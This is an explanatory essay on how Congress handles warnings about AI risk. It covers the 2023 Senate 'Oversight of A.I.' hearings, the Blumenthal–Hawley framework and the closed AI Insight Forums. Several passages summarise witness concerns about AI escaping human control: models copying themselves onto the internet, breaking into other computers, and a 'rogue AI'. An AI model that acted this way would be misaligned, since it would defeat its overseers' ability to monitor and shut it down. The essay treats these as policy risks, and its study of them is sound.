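# Legislatures and warnings about AI risk: testimony since 2023, the laws that followed, and the speed of AI development

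## What a legislative hearing is and what it obliges anyone to do

Since May 2023, the heads of AI companies and prominent researchers have told legislatures in the United States and elsewhere that advanced AI could cause grave harm. Many of them gave these warnings at hearings, which are formal sessions where a legislative committee questions witnesses, usually in public and on the record. The warnings mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computation used to train them.

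A hearing does not oblige a legislature to pass a law. After hearing a warning, a committee of the US House of Representatives or Senate may draft a bill about it or turn to another subject, and the witness has no say in that decision.

### Kinds of hearing

*Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, divides hearings into four types. A legislative hearing gathers information on the subject of one or more bills that the committee expects to advance. At an oversight hearing, members review how the executive branch carries out existing policy. Investigative hearings usually deal with alleged wrongdoing, and at confirmation hearings senators question the president's nominees.

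The boundaries between types of hearing are not strict. On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, at a session with "Oversight of A.I." in its title, but the three witnesses listed in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) came from two companies and a university, not the executive branch.

Whether a bill has already been introduced affects what happens to a warning. A committee can hold an exploratory hearing to learn about a subject before a bill exists. A hearing on a particular bill is called a bill hearing.

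### Witnesses, the oath and the record

Nobody can testify without an invitation. In the Senate, committee staff identify candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter, according to the volume on arranging witnesses in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees generally try to cover a range of views, but they may hear only one side. If most of the minority party's members on a committee ask in time, they may call their own witnesses on at least one day. They seldom invoke this rule formally, and the two parties usually agree on the list. A committee can subpoena (legally compel) someone who declines, though most people welcome the chance to testify. Staff may also put a celebrity in the running order to attract the press.

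The witness normally files a written statement at least a day ahead and delivers a short version aloud. Senators then take turns asking questions, and some committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness in the first round. Most Senate committees need only one member present to take testimony, according to the volume on testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), so a warning can enter the record with a single senator in the room.

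Any senator may administer an oath to a witness. Most committees rarely do so at legislative hearings; sworn testimony is more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something material commits perjury, so the oath has some force when a witness reports facts, such as the results of a company's own safety tests. It has much less force when a witness makes a prediction, because a sincere prediction can still be wrong.

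After a hearing, senators often send witnesses written questions, and the committee may print the answers with the transcript. A witness who ran out of time on a technical point can then answer it properly. Senate committees must also post a transcript or recording of an open hearing, normally within 21 business days. Anyone can later compare a company's conduct with this dated public record.

### How a bill becomes law in Congress

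Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The bill then normally goes to a committee that handles its subject, and the committee's chair decides whether to take it up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can pursue in detail. Most bills stop at this stage without a vote because the chair never schedules them.

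If the chair takes up a bill, the committee may or may not hold a hearing on it. The decisive step is the markup, where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote. Subcommittees can hold hearings and, in some committees, markups, but only a full committee can report a bill. The senators who questioned Altman in May 2023 were sitting as a subcommittee, so that panel could not have sent a bill to the Senate floor even if its members had all agreed on one.

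A reported bill joins a calendar, a list of measures eligible for debate, and many go no further. In the House, majority-party leaders largely choose what comes up. Most bills they bring to the floor come up under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate, bars floor amendments, and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. For most other bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, proposes tailored terms of debate, and the bill then needs only a simple majority to pass.

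The Senate is slower by design. Under its rules, a bare majority cannot end debate on a bill, so senators can filibuster, that is, prolong debate to delay or prevent a vote. To break a filibuster, sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, and two session days later three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 of its 100 members, must vote for it. The Senate can then consider the bill for at most 30 more hours, and passing it takes only a simple majority. Senators can also debate whether to take up the bill at all, so its supporters may need 60 votes to begin considering it and 60 again to end debate on it. The Senate often skips these steps by unanimous consent, but any one senator can prevent that by objecting.

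Senate amendments usually do not have to concern the subject of the bill, so a senator can try to attach an AI provision to an unrelated measure. Bills that Congress has to pass each year, such as the defence authorization act, are attractive for this purpose.

Both chambers have to agree to the same text. They either send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee to negotiate one version, on which each chamber then votes. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress seldom gets the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a veto. A federal law may also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Stricter state laws survive if the federal law sets only a minimum standard (a "floor"), but not if it sets a maximum (a "ceiling").

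All of this has to happen within a single Congress, which lasts two years. The 118th ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th ends in January 2027. Bills survive recesses and the break between a Congress's two annual sessions, but they die when the last session adjourns for good, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016) explains. This includes bills that have already passed out of committee, according to *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed by the end* (2010), from Senator Bingaman's office. A member can reintroduce a bill in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again. Treaties are an exception, since they stay before the Senate until it acts or the president withdraws them.

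A warning given early in a Congress leaves more time to pass a bill before that Congress ends. When Altman testified, in the fifth month of the 118th Congress, a bill had about twenty months to clear every stage. A bill prompted by testimony in the autumn of an election year would have a few weeks, many of them after the election for the next Congress.

### No duty to respond

A witness's warning does not automatically start the legislative process. As the Congressional Research Service points out, no rule requires a committee to draft legislation from what it has heard, or to mark up and report a bill because it held hearings. With a few exceptions, such as the annual budget resolution, a committee can also advance a bill without a hearing. A witness before Congress can expect questions and a transcript, while in some other countries the government must at least reply to a committee's report.

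No single committee in Congress is responsible for AI either. In the Senate, a bill usually goes to the committee responsible for its main subject, although several committees may consider it in turn or at the same time, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*. In the House, the Speaker sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and names one as primary. Each committee may work only on its own part and decides for itself whether to hold a hearing. A broad AI bill could touch consumer protection, civil liability, export controls and military purchasing, which different committees oversee.

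These rules assign bills to committees but don't make any committee responsible for responding to a warning. Committees can hold exploratory hearings without a bill, so several can question the same people about the same danger while each leaves the drafting to the others. If none of them writes a bill, they have broken no rule.

### What committees learn from witnesses

Testimony that binds nobody may still inform the people who write laws. *Hearings on the Hill*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, presents the largest body of evidence on what Congress hears, covering 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 published hearings from 1961 through 2018. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, an article from the same project, gives a total of 755,540 witnesses from 1960 on. Most of the difference is probably the 23,519 witnesses in the larger count with no recorded affiliation. Officials of executive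 agencies make up a quarter of the witnesses with a known affiliation, corporations just under 9 percent, and think tanks and universities about 8.5 percent.

The authors set out to measure how much "analytical information" each kind of witness supplies, meaning falsifiable statements about the policy under consideration, as opposed to anecdote and personal experience. They could not check hundreds of thousands of testimonies by hand, so they counted keywords in transcripts of House hearings from the 105th to the 114th Congress (1997 to early 2017). The keywords came from a standard dictionary's category for cognitive language, words that members often use when seeking information, and similar word stems. A witness's score is the share of the witness's words that are on this list. The authors then compared types of witness, adjusting for the committee, the issue and the Congress.

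Agency officials and people from think tanks and research organisations scored highest, while ordinary citizens and representatives of religious institutions scored lowest. The gap is modest in absolute terms, with officials using about 1.7 more keywords per hundred words than citizens, or about 32 more in an average testimony of 1,923 words. Because the score measures vocabulary, a high score means that a witness used the language of analysts, and a confident but wrong forecast about AI could score as well as a correct one.

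Ban and colleagues also found that the guest list changes with the purpose of the hearing. At exploratory hearings in the House, committees invited larger shares of officials, researchers and corporate witnesses. The authors' explanation is that a chair who has not yet backed a bill has no position to defend and can afford to learn. At bill hearings the committee invited more people from a wider range of groups, and larger shares came from labour unions, trade associations and membership organisations. By then, the argument goes, members want to know who will support the bill, who will fight it and what that could cost them at an election. To measure the range of a panel, the authors use

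$$D = 1 - \sum_k s_k^2,$$

where $s_k$ is the share of witnesses who belong to type $k$ out of 18. Four agency officials give a $D$ of 0; four witnesses of four different types give 0.75.

On this account, company executives get their best access early, while a committee is still forming its ideas, and the organised interests that a law would affect take part in greater numbers once there is a draft law to debate. An exploratory hearing full of experts may therefore be a poor guide to how a bill on the same subject will fare.

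Ban and colleagues report that testimony contains less analytical information as the ideological divide within a committee widens, and more when more members attend and speak. They interpret the first result as partisan display crowding out fact-finding. That is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because members ask more political questions, leaving witnesses less time to give the same facts.

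The project's strongest evidence about cause and effect concerns technical advice. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House led the abolition of the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had created in 1972 to advise it on emerging technologies. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, with the others before and after the change. The share of research-based witnesses at the two committees' hearings fell by at least 24 percent from its earlier average. Congress had cut committee staff at the same time, and may have lost the people who knew which outside experts to call in the office's place. Two committees are limited evidence for a general rule, but the result is a reason to doubt that Congress automatically finds the expertise it needs on technical subjects.

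The project's data cannot show whether testimony causes laws. Ban and colleagues measured whom committees invited and how the witnesses spoke, but did not trace what became of the bills. Even tracing them would not be enough, because the chair makes the final decision on witnesses and also picks the bills for markup. A hearing and a law may both follow from a decision the chair had already made. Ban and colleagues do cite older case studies in which information aired at hearings affected the content of bills. They also quote Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Altman, saying in September 2023 that he could tie proposals in his AI framework to specific comments by witnesses. A chair's credit to his own witnesses is weak evidence of their influence, though, and a framework still has to become a bill and get through markup.

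## 2023: AI company leaders testify to the US Senate

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, chaired by Senator Blumenthal, held six hearings under the title "Oversight of A.I." during the 118th Congress. At the first two, on 16 May and 25 July 2023, six witnesses testified about the risks of AI and what Congress should do about them. Two ran companies building frontier models, one was an IBM executive and three were academics. Blumenthal swore in all six, as is the committee's custom.

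### The hearing of 16 May

Blumenthal opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches, and OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had written the words. Thirteen senators attended some part of the next three hours, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the session, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Altman told the senators that government regulation would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", guessed that Altman had meant the effect on jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, pointed out that Altman had not answered the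 question. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways. He did not say how or when this might happen, and he did not repeat his claim about humanity's existence.

He was more definite about elections. He said one of his greatest concerns was that models could manipulate and persuade people one at a time, with a presidential election due the following year.

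Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards that a model must meet before release, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts to audit compliance.

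Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computation used in training, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, or help create novel biological agents. Developers below the threshold would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, and not for what models could do in 2023. He said reaching AGI "may take a long time", but by the end of the hearing he described it as "maybe not super far" away.

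Marcus was mostly worried about systems already on the market. He said they would produce "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", which outsiders could use to influence elections and insiders to manipulate markets. He described a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Another advised someone posing as a 13-year-old on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. He was unsure about the longer term. He said AGI might take 50 years and would then replace a large fraction of human jobs, and that AI that substantially improves itself could come in two years or in twenty.

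He asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to medicines. A developer would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms before giving a product to 100 million people. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release and recall them if necessary, and he asked for public funding for safety research.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both men about what the law should regulate. IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, companies would have to assess AI's effects on the public, and nobody should be tricked into dealing with a machine. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said "I don't think so", though she said some tools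 might need a licence. She later conceded to Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine needing a specialised agency alongside them, she said "absolutely", but her final advice was still to regulate uses.

Hirono identified the weak point in IBM's approach. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator that sorts products by use has trouble placing it. Montgomery defended her approach as fast, since regulators could act at once on harms within their fields. A company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible, whether a person or a program made the decision. Rules on use work when the user is accountable, as a bank is, but they do much less about a capability that anyone can misuse, which was the kind of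 danger Amodei described in July.

Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about an open letter that had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest. Marcus had signed it but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back mass deployment, not research. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical, and Booker said that nobody was going to pause.

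### The hearing of 25 July

Only five senators came to the second hearing, held on an afternoon when many were flying back to Washington. The hearing's printed record is another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Four days before the hearing, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

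Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, grouped the risks by when he expected them. He said that bias, misinformation and loss of privacy were already here, that misuse of AI for science and engineering would come next, and that danger from models acting on their own would come last. He focused on misuse, particularly in biology.

He said Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and this scarcity protects the public. The AI tools of mid-2023 could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems Anthropic expected "in 2 to 3 years" suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would by then "fill in all the missing pieces", thereby "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale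 biological attacks".

Amodei was extrapolating a trend in what AI tools could do, not predicting an attack. He put no number on "substantial" and gave the senators no test results in his spoken evidence, although he said that Anthropic had briefed officials and that they found the results disquieting. The period he described ran from July 2025 to July 2026. At the end of the hearing, he told the senators to "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" for having restraints in place.

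Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on companies' servers, and to require safety tests before release, some run by outside parties and government security experts. He also asked for research money, because the science of testing was "in its infancy" and a poor test would let a dangerous model pass with official approval. He was open to either a new or an existing agency running the tests, as long as it happened quickly.

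Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, was most worried that people would lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. He said researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but he and others now thought it could arrive "within a few years or decades". The possibility that it could arrive in five years worried him because he thought effective protection would take longer to build. He wanted licences, independent audits, a stop to the public release of the largest models, and at least as much spending worldwide on safety as on making AI more capable.

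Bengio also came closest at either hearing to giving a probability. He said that, by his calculations, good regulation could reduce the chance of a "rogue AI" by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not say what the chance would be without such regulation, so senators could tell that he thought regulation would help a great deal, but not how likely he thought a rogue AI was.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, shared the worry about control. He said that designers understood how older AI systems worked, but large language models have up to trillions of parameters and nobody knows what objectives they have absorbed in training. He supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency, and added a shut-off switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He put most weight on compulsory recall. If a system broke a rule, such as by helping terrorists build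 a biological weapon, its maker would have to withdraw it until it could show that this would never happen again. A company that did not understand its own product might then go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to spend money on understanding it. Russell thought this incentive was necessary because, by the figures he had seen, about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, a rate roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation.

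| Witness | Harm | Date or probability | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Manipulation of voters; unspecified "significant harm to the world" | The 2024 election; no firm date for the rest | Agency to license the most capable models; tests before release; independent audits |
| Montgomery, IBM | Bias, misinformation, deception | None | Rules for high-risk uses; disclosure; impact assessments |
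| Marcus, New York University | Mass-produced falsehoods, bad medical advice, cybercrime; later, job losses | Already happening; AGI in perhaps 50 years | Review before wide release; agency with recall powers; safety research |
| Amodei, Anthropic | More people able to carry out biological attacks | "Substantial risk" in 2 to 3 years | Secure supply chain; tests before release; money for the science of testing |
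| Bengio, Mila | Loss of control; malicious use | Human-level AI in a few years or decades | Licences; audits; no public release of the largest models; safety research |
| Russell, Berkeley | Loss of control; personalised disinformation | None | Agency; licences; outside tests; compulsory recall; shut-off switch |

Blumenthal shortened some of these estimates when he repeated them. He told the July panel that "superhuman AI" was perhaps "just a couple of years" away, not decades, and said he believed all three witnesses agreed. Bengio answered that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei had given two to three years only for biological risks and expected fully autonomous models later, though perhaps not much later.

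### What the senators undertook to do

In May Blumenthal said Congress had faced the same choice over social media as it now faced over AI. It had "failed to seize that moment", he said, and as a result predators and toxic content were now reaching children. He said Congress had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, attributed part of the problem to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He said the government had given a young industry room to grow and that he did not like the outcome. He also said the Senate was created to slow things down.

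Altman accepted the criticism of social media but told Senator Amy Klobuchar that "this is not social media". He argued that one person uses ChatGPT to draft something, and any harm from the text comes when it spreads elsewhere. That is a fair point about the products, but the senators were mainly comparing their own responses to the two technologies, and a legislature can be slow to regulate both even if they differ.

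The senators made only modest promises in May. Blumenthal called the session the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI" and said more industry leaders would follow. Graham wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. Senator Peter Welch said Congress could not keep up with technology, and he and Senator Michael Bennet planned to reintroduce a bill to create a digital commission.

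By July Blumenthal had decided that the country needed some kind of regulator, and he said that the purpose of the hearing was to prepare "real laws, enforceable laws". He listed the parts on which he thought the two parties were converging:

- licences for companies doing high-risk AI development;
- testing and auditing by independent parties;
- legal limits on some uses connected with elections and nuclear weapons;
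- labels on AI output, and access to data for researchers.

Bills already covered parts of this list. By May, Klobuchar had introduced one on political advertisements with Booker and Bennet, and she and Blumenthal supported another that would require social media companies to share data with researchers. A few weeks before the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Hawley said would guarantee that Americans could take AI companies to court.

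Blumenthal had warned in May that an agency without money and scientific expertise would be useless, because the companies' scientists would "run circles around" it. Hawley had doubts about the Senate, where he said he had heard plenty of talk about the big technology companies but seen "absolutely zero movement" to bring a meaningful bill to the floor. Neither he nor Blumenthal controlled which bills reached the floor, and he asked whether the leaders of either party would act.

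### Leach's study of the six hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined all six hearings in the series, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then did a thematic analysis, marking passages, most of them about three lines long, and grouping them into recurring ideas. Leach looked in particular for ideas that rested on familiar beliefs about technological progress or on the industry's account of the public interest.

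The paper's methods section has 21 witnesses, but its results section has 16, ten of them from industry. The appendix lists 17 for the first five hearings alone, so 16 cannot be right, and the sixth hearing would bring the total to 21. The appendix lists eight of the 17 only as technology industry, and Marcus and Bengio as both academia and industry. Industry's share at the first five hearings was therefore 47 percent without those two and 59 percent with them. Industry was the largest group either way, but Leach's word "overwhelmingly" is too strong, especially since the higher figure depends on counting two men who wanted tighter control of the industry.

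Leach argues that senators took up three ideas that industry witnesses brought to the hearings. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman spoke of one day helping to cure cancer, and Russell estimated the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach observes that senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications and treat future benefits as established. Blumenthal did much the same with predictions of when dangers would arrive.

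The second idea is that nobody can stop AI. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia, who said that the "genie is already out of the bottle", and Booker, who used the same image. Leach argues that this belief kept senators from considering laws to slow development. The third idea is that American companies must lead so that American values prevail over China's. Leach thinks this made strict regulation look foreign.

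The quotations are real and the ideas do recur, but the evidence that senators got them from industry is weaker. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, and Dally did so at the third. Durbin and Blumenthal both listed AI's benefits in their opening statements in May, before any witness spoke, though they may have picked up the ideas from companies in private. Leach also treats Montgomery's precision regulation as part of a distinctively American, hands-off approach, yet Montgomery twice cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of what IBM wanted. Believing that AI was coming did not rule out restraint, since Blumenthal rejected a pause but supported licensing. The paper offers representative quotations but does not count how often each idea was raised or disputed, so it cannot show how dominant the three ideas were.

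### Licensing and the companies' motives

Durbin could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". One explanation is that the companies hoped to gain from regulation. A company with hundreds of lawyers and engineers can bear the cost of obtaining a licence more easily than a new rival can. In May, Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. He said government might appear to act but only "keep out the little players". Hawley thought this usually happened to agencies, and Blumenthal warned that rules can help big companies get bigger. Leach adds that the largest companies often invoke small business for their own ends, and that in AI they buy start-ups or hire away their founders.

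Altman said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, and that Congress should leave room for start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers. Marcus said he fully agreed, and added regulatory capture, a concern Altman had just addressed, to the list of risks.

Altman's exemption partly answers the objection. It spares small companies, but a challenger that trained a model good enough to compete with OpenAI's would cross the threshold and need a licence too. The agency would also have to recruit experts, and when Kennedy asked who was qualified to run it, Altman offered to send recommendations. Altman saw a safety benefit in having few companies at the frontier, since the government would have fewer to watch, but he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice.

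The best evidence against the view that company leaders backed licensing purely out of self-interest is that Marcus, Bengio and Russell, all academics, also supported licensing or review before release. None of them had a leading commercial model to protect. Amodei also warned that once a company publishes a very large model, it can no longer monitor misuse or cut off a user. That argument worked against Meta, a competitor that had released its LLaMA models, but Bengio, who had nothing to sell, went further and wanted no more such releases. Self-interest could explain IBM's position just as easily, since a company that deploys AI for business clients might well prefer rules on uses to a licence for building models.

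Hawley proposed avoiding regulatory capture by letting anyone harmed by AI sue the company under a new federal law. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for example over mass-produced misinformation. Hawley asked whether lawsuits were really slower than Congress, and said the threat of a suit was powerful in itself. By July Blumenthal was recommending private lawsuits as a check on a captured agency, so on this view the country could have both an agency and lawsuits.

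### Distant risks and present harms

Another complaint was that talk of the future distracted Congress from current harms. Leach argues that promised benefits do this by making those harms seem acceptable. The harms Leach considers neglected include scams aimed at older people, discrimination, and environmental damage from data centres. Montgomery had made a related point in May, when Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency. She said one danger was failing to hold companies accountable for "the harms that they're causing today".

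The complaint does not fit the May hearing well. Senators asked about elections, musicians' copyright, local newspapers, children's safety and languages other than English. Near the end, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that current risks had taken up most of the time and thought this was appropriate. He asked only that the senators also discuss what more capable systems would bring.

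The July hearing spent more time on catastrophe, but senators still raised present harms. Klobuchar asked Amodei about criminals who clone a granddaughter's voice to empty her grandmother's bank account, which is very close to one of Leach's examples. Hawley read out a newspaper report that workers in Kenya had screened violent and sexual text for OpenAI for an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. Leach's point about the environment is better supported. In May Marcus mentioned the energy used in training, but only as a reason for countries to agree on common rules, and no senator followed up on it.

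Amodei answered that Congress could address present and future dangers together. Once the law required companies to test their models, he said, regulators could add a test for each kind of danger, from misinformation now to biological weapons in two or three years and self-copying systems after that. This approach works for harms that testers can find in a model before release. It would not help with the Kenyan workers' pay or a songwriter's lost income, which would need separate laws.

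## Late 2023 to January 2025: closed forums, a roadmap and bills that lapsed

Six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published the outline of an AI law. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year.

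### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

The text on Senator Richard Blumenthal's website would require any company developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

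Victims could sue AI companies, and Section 230 would not protect them from these suits. Export controls would keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have to disclose information about their training data and the safety of their models, and companies that used AI to make important decisions about people would have to offer human review.

On 12 September 2023, at the subcommittee's third AI hearing, Blumenthal said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". He was right about much of the framework. Altman, Bengio and Russell had asked for licences, Altman and Bengio had asked for independent audits, and Amodei had asked for tests before release. The conflict-of-interest rules addressed regulatory capture, a danger Marcus had raised in May.

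Other parts of the framework fit the testimony less well. Blumenthal and Hawley were already forming a plan, and they took from the testimony what suited it. The Section 230 clause came from a bill they had introduced before the July hearing. Altman had told Hirono that he did not want licences for what models could do in 2023, yet the framework's only example of a general-purpose model was his company's GPT-4. The senators left out the compulsory recalls that Russell had proposed and the ban that Bengio had proposed on releasing the largest models to the public.

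The witnesses on 12 September disagreed about the plan, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported licences and compared them to the certificate an airliner needs before an airline can fly it. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, called uncontrollable AGI "science fiction, not reality". He thought Congress could regulate the use of models but would struggle to regulate their creation, because even a very large model fits on a USB drive and developers could train one in another country. He also warned that strict limits on chip exports might hand the lead to foreign chip makers. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that argument.

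Ossoff asked Dally how the law should determine which models need a licence, and said Congress would have to define this in words. Dally answered that it depended on the application, which had also been IBM's position in May. The framework did not settle the question either, since a company could not tell from the word "sophisticated" whether its model was covered.

Blumenthal told the hearing he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. In September 2024, AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies, still listed the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as a proposal.

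### Nine closed forums

Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, announced a separate series of "AI Insight Forums" in a speech in June 2023. He thought traditional hearings were too slow and the wrong format for AI, Axios (2023) reported. Committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation. The first forum took place behind closed doors on 13 September, the day after Smith and Dally testified.

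Senators ask the questions at a hearing, but Schumer wanted experts "talking to one another" while senators "just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. He chose Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich as co-hosts to guide the discussion with him. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported beforehand that other senators would not be able to make remarks or question the speakers.

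*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is the fullest independent account of the series. More than 65 senators came to the first forum to hear 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. About 60 percent of the guests were public figures from well-known technology companies. When Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. They disagreed about whether regulation required a new agency or could be handled by existing bodies.

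The other eight forums ran from 24 October to 6 December and covered innovation, work, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, catastrophic risk, and national security. More than 150 experts took part in the series. Of the first 108 guests, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Industry's share was 41 percent, compared with 47 percent in the lower estimate for Blumenthal's first five public hearings, though the two counts may classify people differently. The balance varied between sessions, and the national security forum's 21 guests included only two from civil society groups and one from a union.

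The forum on catastrophic risk, on 6 December, dealt most directly with the warnings that Bengio and Russell had given in July. Both attended, along with senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Schumer gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI could go wrong, gave a figure in the double digits. Russell rejected the question, arguing that the outcome depended on people's decisions. He said afterwards that some guests had answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any part of the session.

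Senator Chuck Schumer's office published the guests' written statements in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but the Senate did not release a full record of the discussion. Outsiders therefore cannot check Russell's tally or ask a guest who answered zero to defend the number. The May hearing, by contrast, was public, so anyone could watch Altman answer a question about humanity's survival by talking about jobs.

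The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, said they chose the format mainly because AI did not fall neatly under any single committee and because experts who seldom met could challenge one another more candidly in private. The first forum reached more senators than either of the subcommittee's first two hearings. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, said she had expected "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot. One drawback was that the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a notable amount of airtime at the fourth forum, which Miller attributes partly to the looser format.

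Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that campaigns for public participation in AI policy, also argue against them in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. In June 2023 they and the youth group Encode Justice had written to Schumer, asking him to hold public hearings and to record and publish any risks that senators identified. They note that even the 9/11 Commission, which dealt with national security, recognised the importance of public hearings. They add that the forums left out people harmed by badly designed AI systems.

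Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the secrecy helped to keep legislation from passing, because without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. This is their weakest point, since Congress held many public hearings on AI in 2023, including three of Blumenthal's, and the bills that followed them stalled as well. Their argument about accountability is stronger, because a company can more easily back away from a position it took in private.

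### From a new agency to rules by sector

By the end of 2023, lawmakers seemed less enthusiastic about creating a new regulator. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) used a program that sorts text by topic to examine 28 congressional hearings on AI from that year. Its author, Ruth Whittaker, concluded that lawmakers began the year discussing a new federal agency and ended it discussing sector-by-sector rules for specific harms. Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and competitiveness, and Democrats to bring up discrimination, misinformation and labour.

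Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, had an interest in this finding. It praised the Senate working group's plan, published in spring 2024, for not calling for a "one-size-fits-all federal agency", and it was also lobbying against state AI laws. Moreover, a count of topics cannot show that lawmakers had changed their minds. Committees on health or finance naturally talk about their own sectors, so a series of hearings in such committees would produce a similar shift even if supporters of an agency had not changed their position. Still, the Senate plan fits Whittaker's description.

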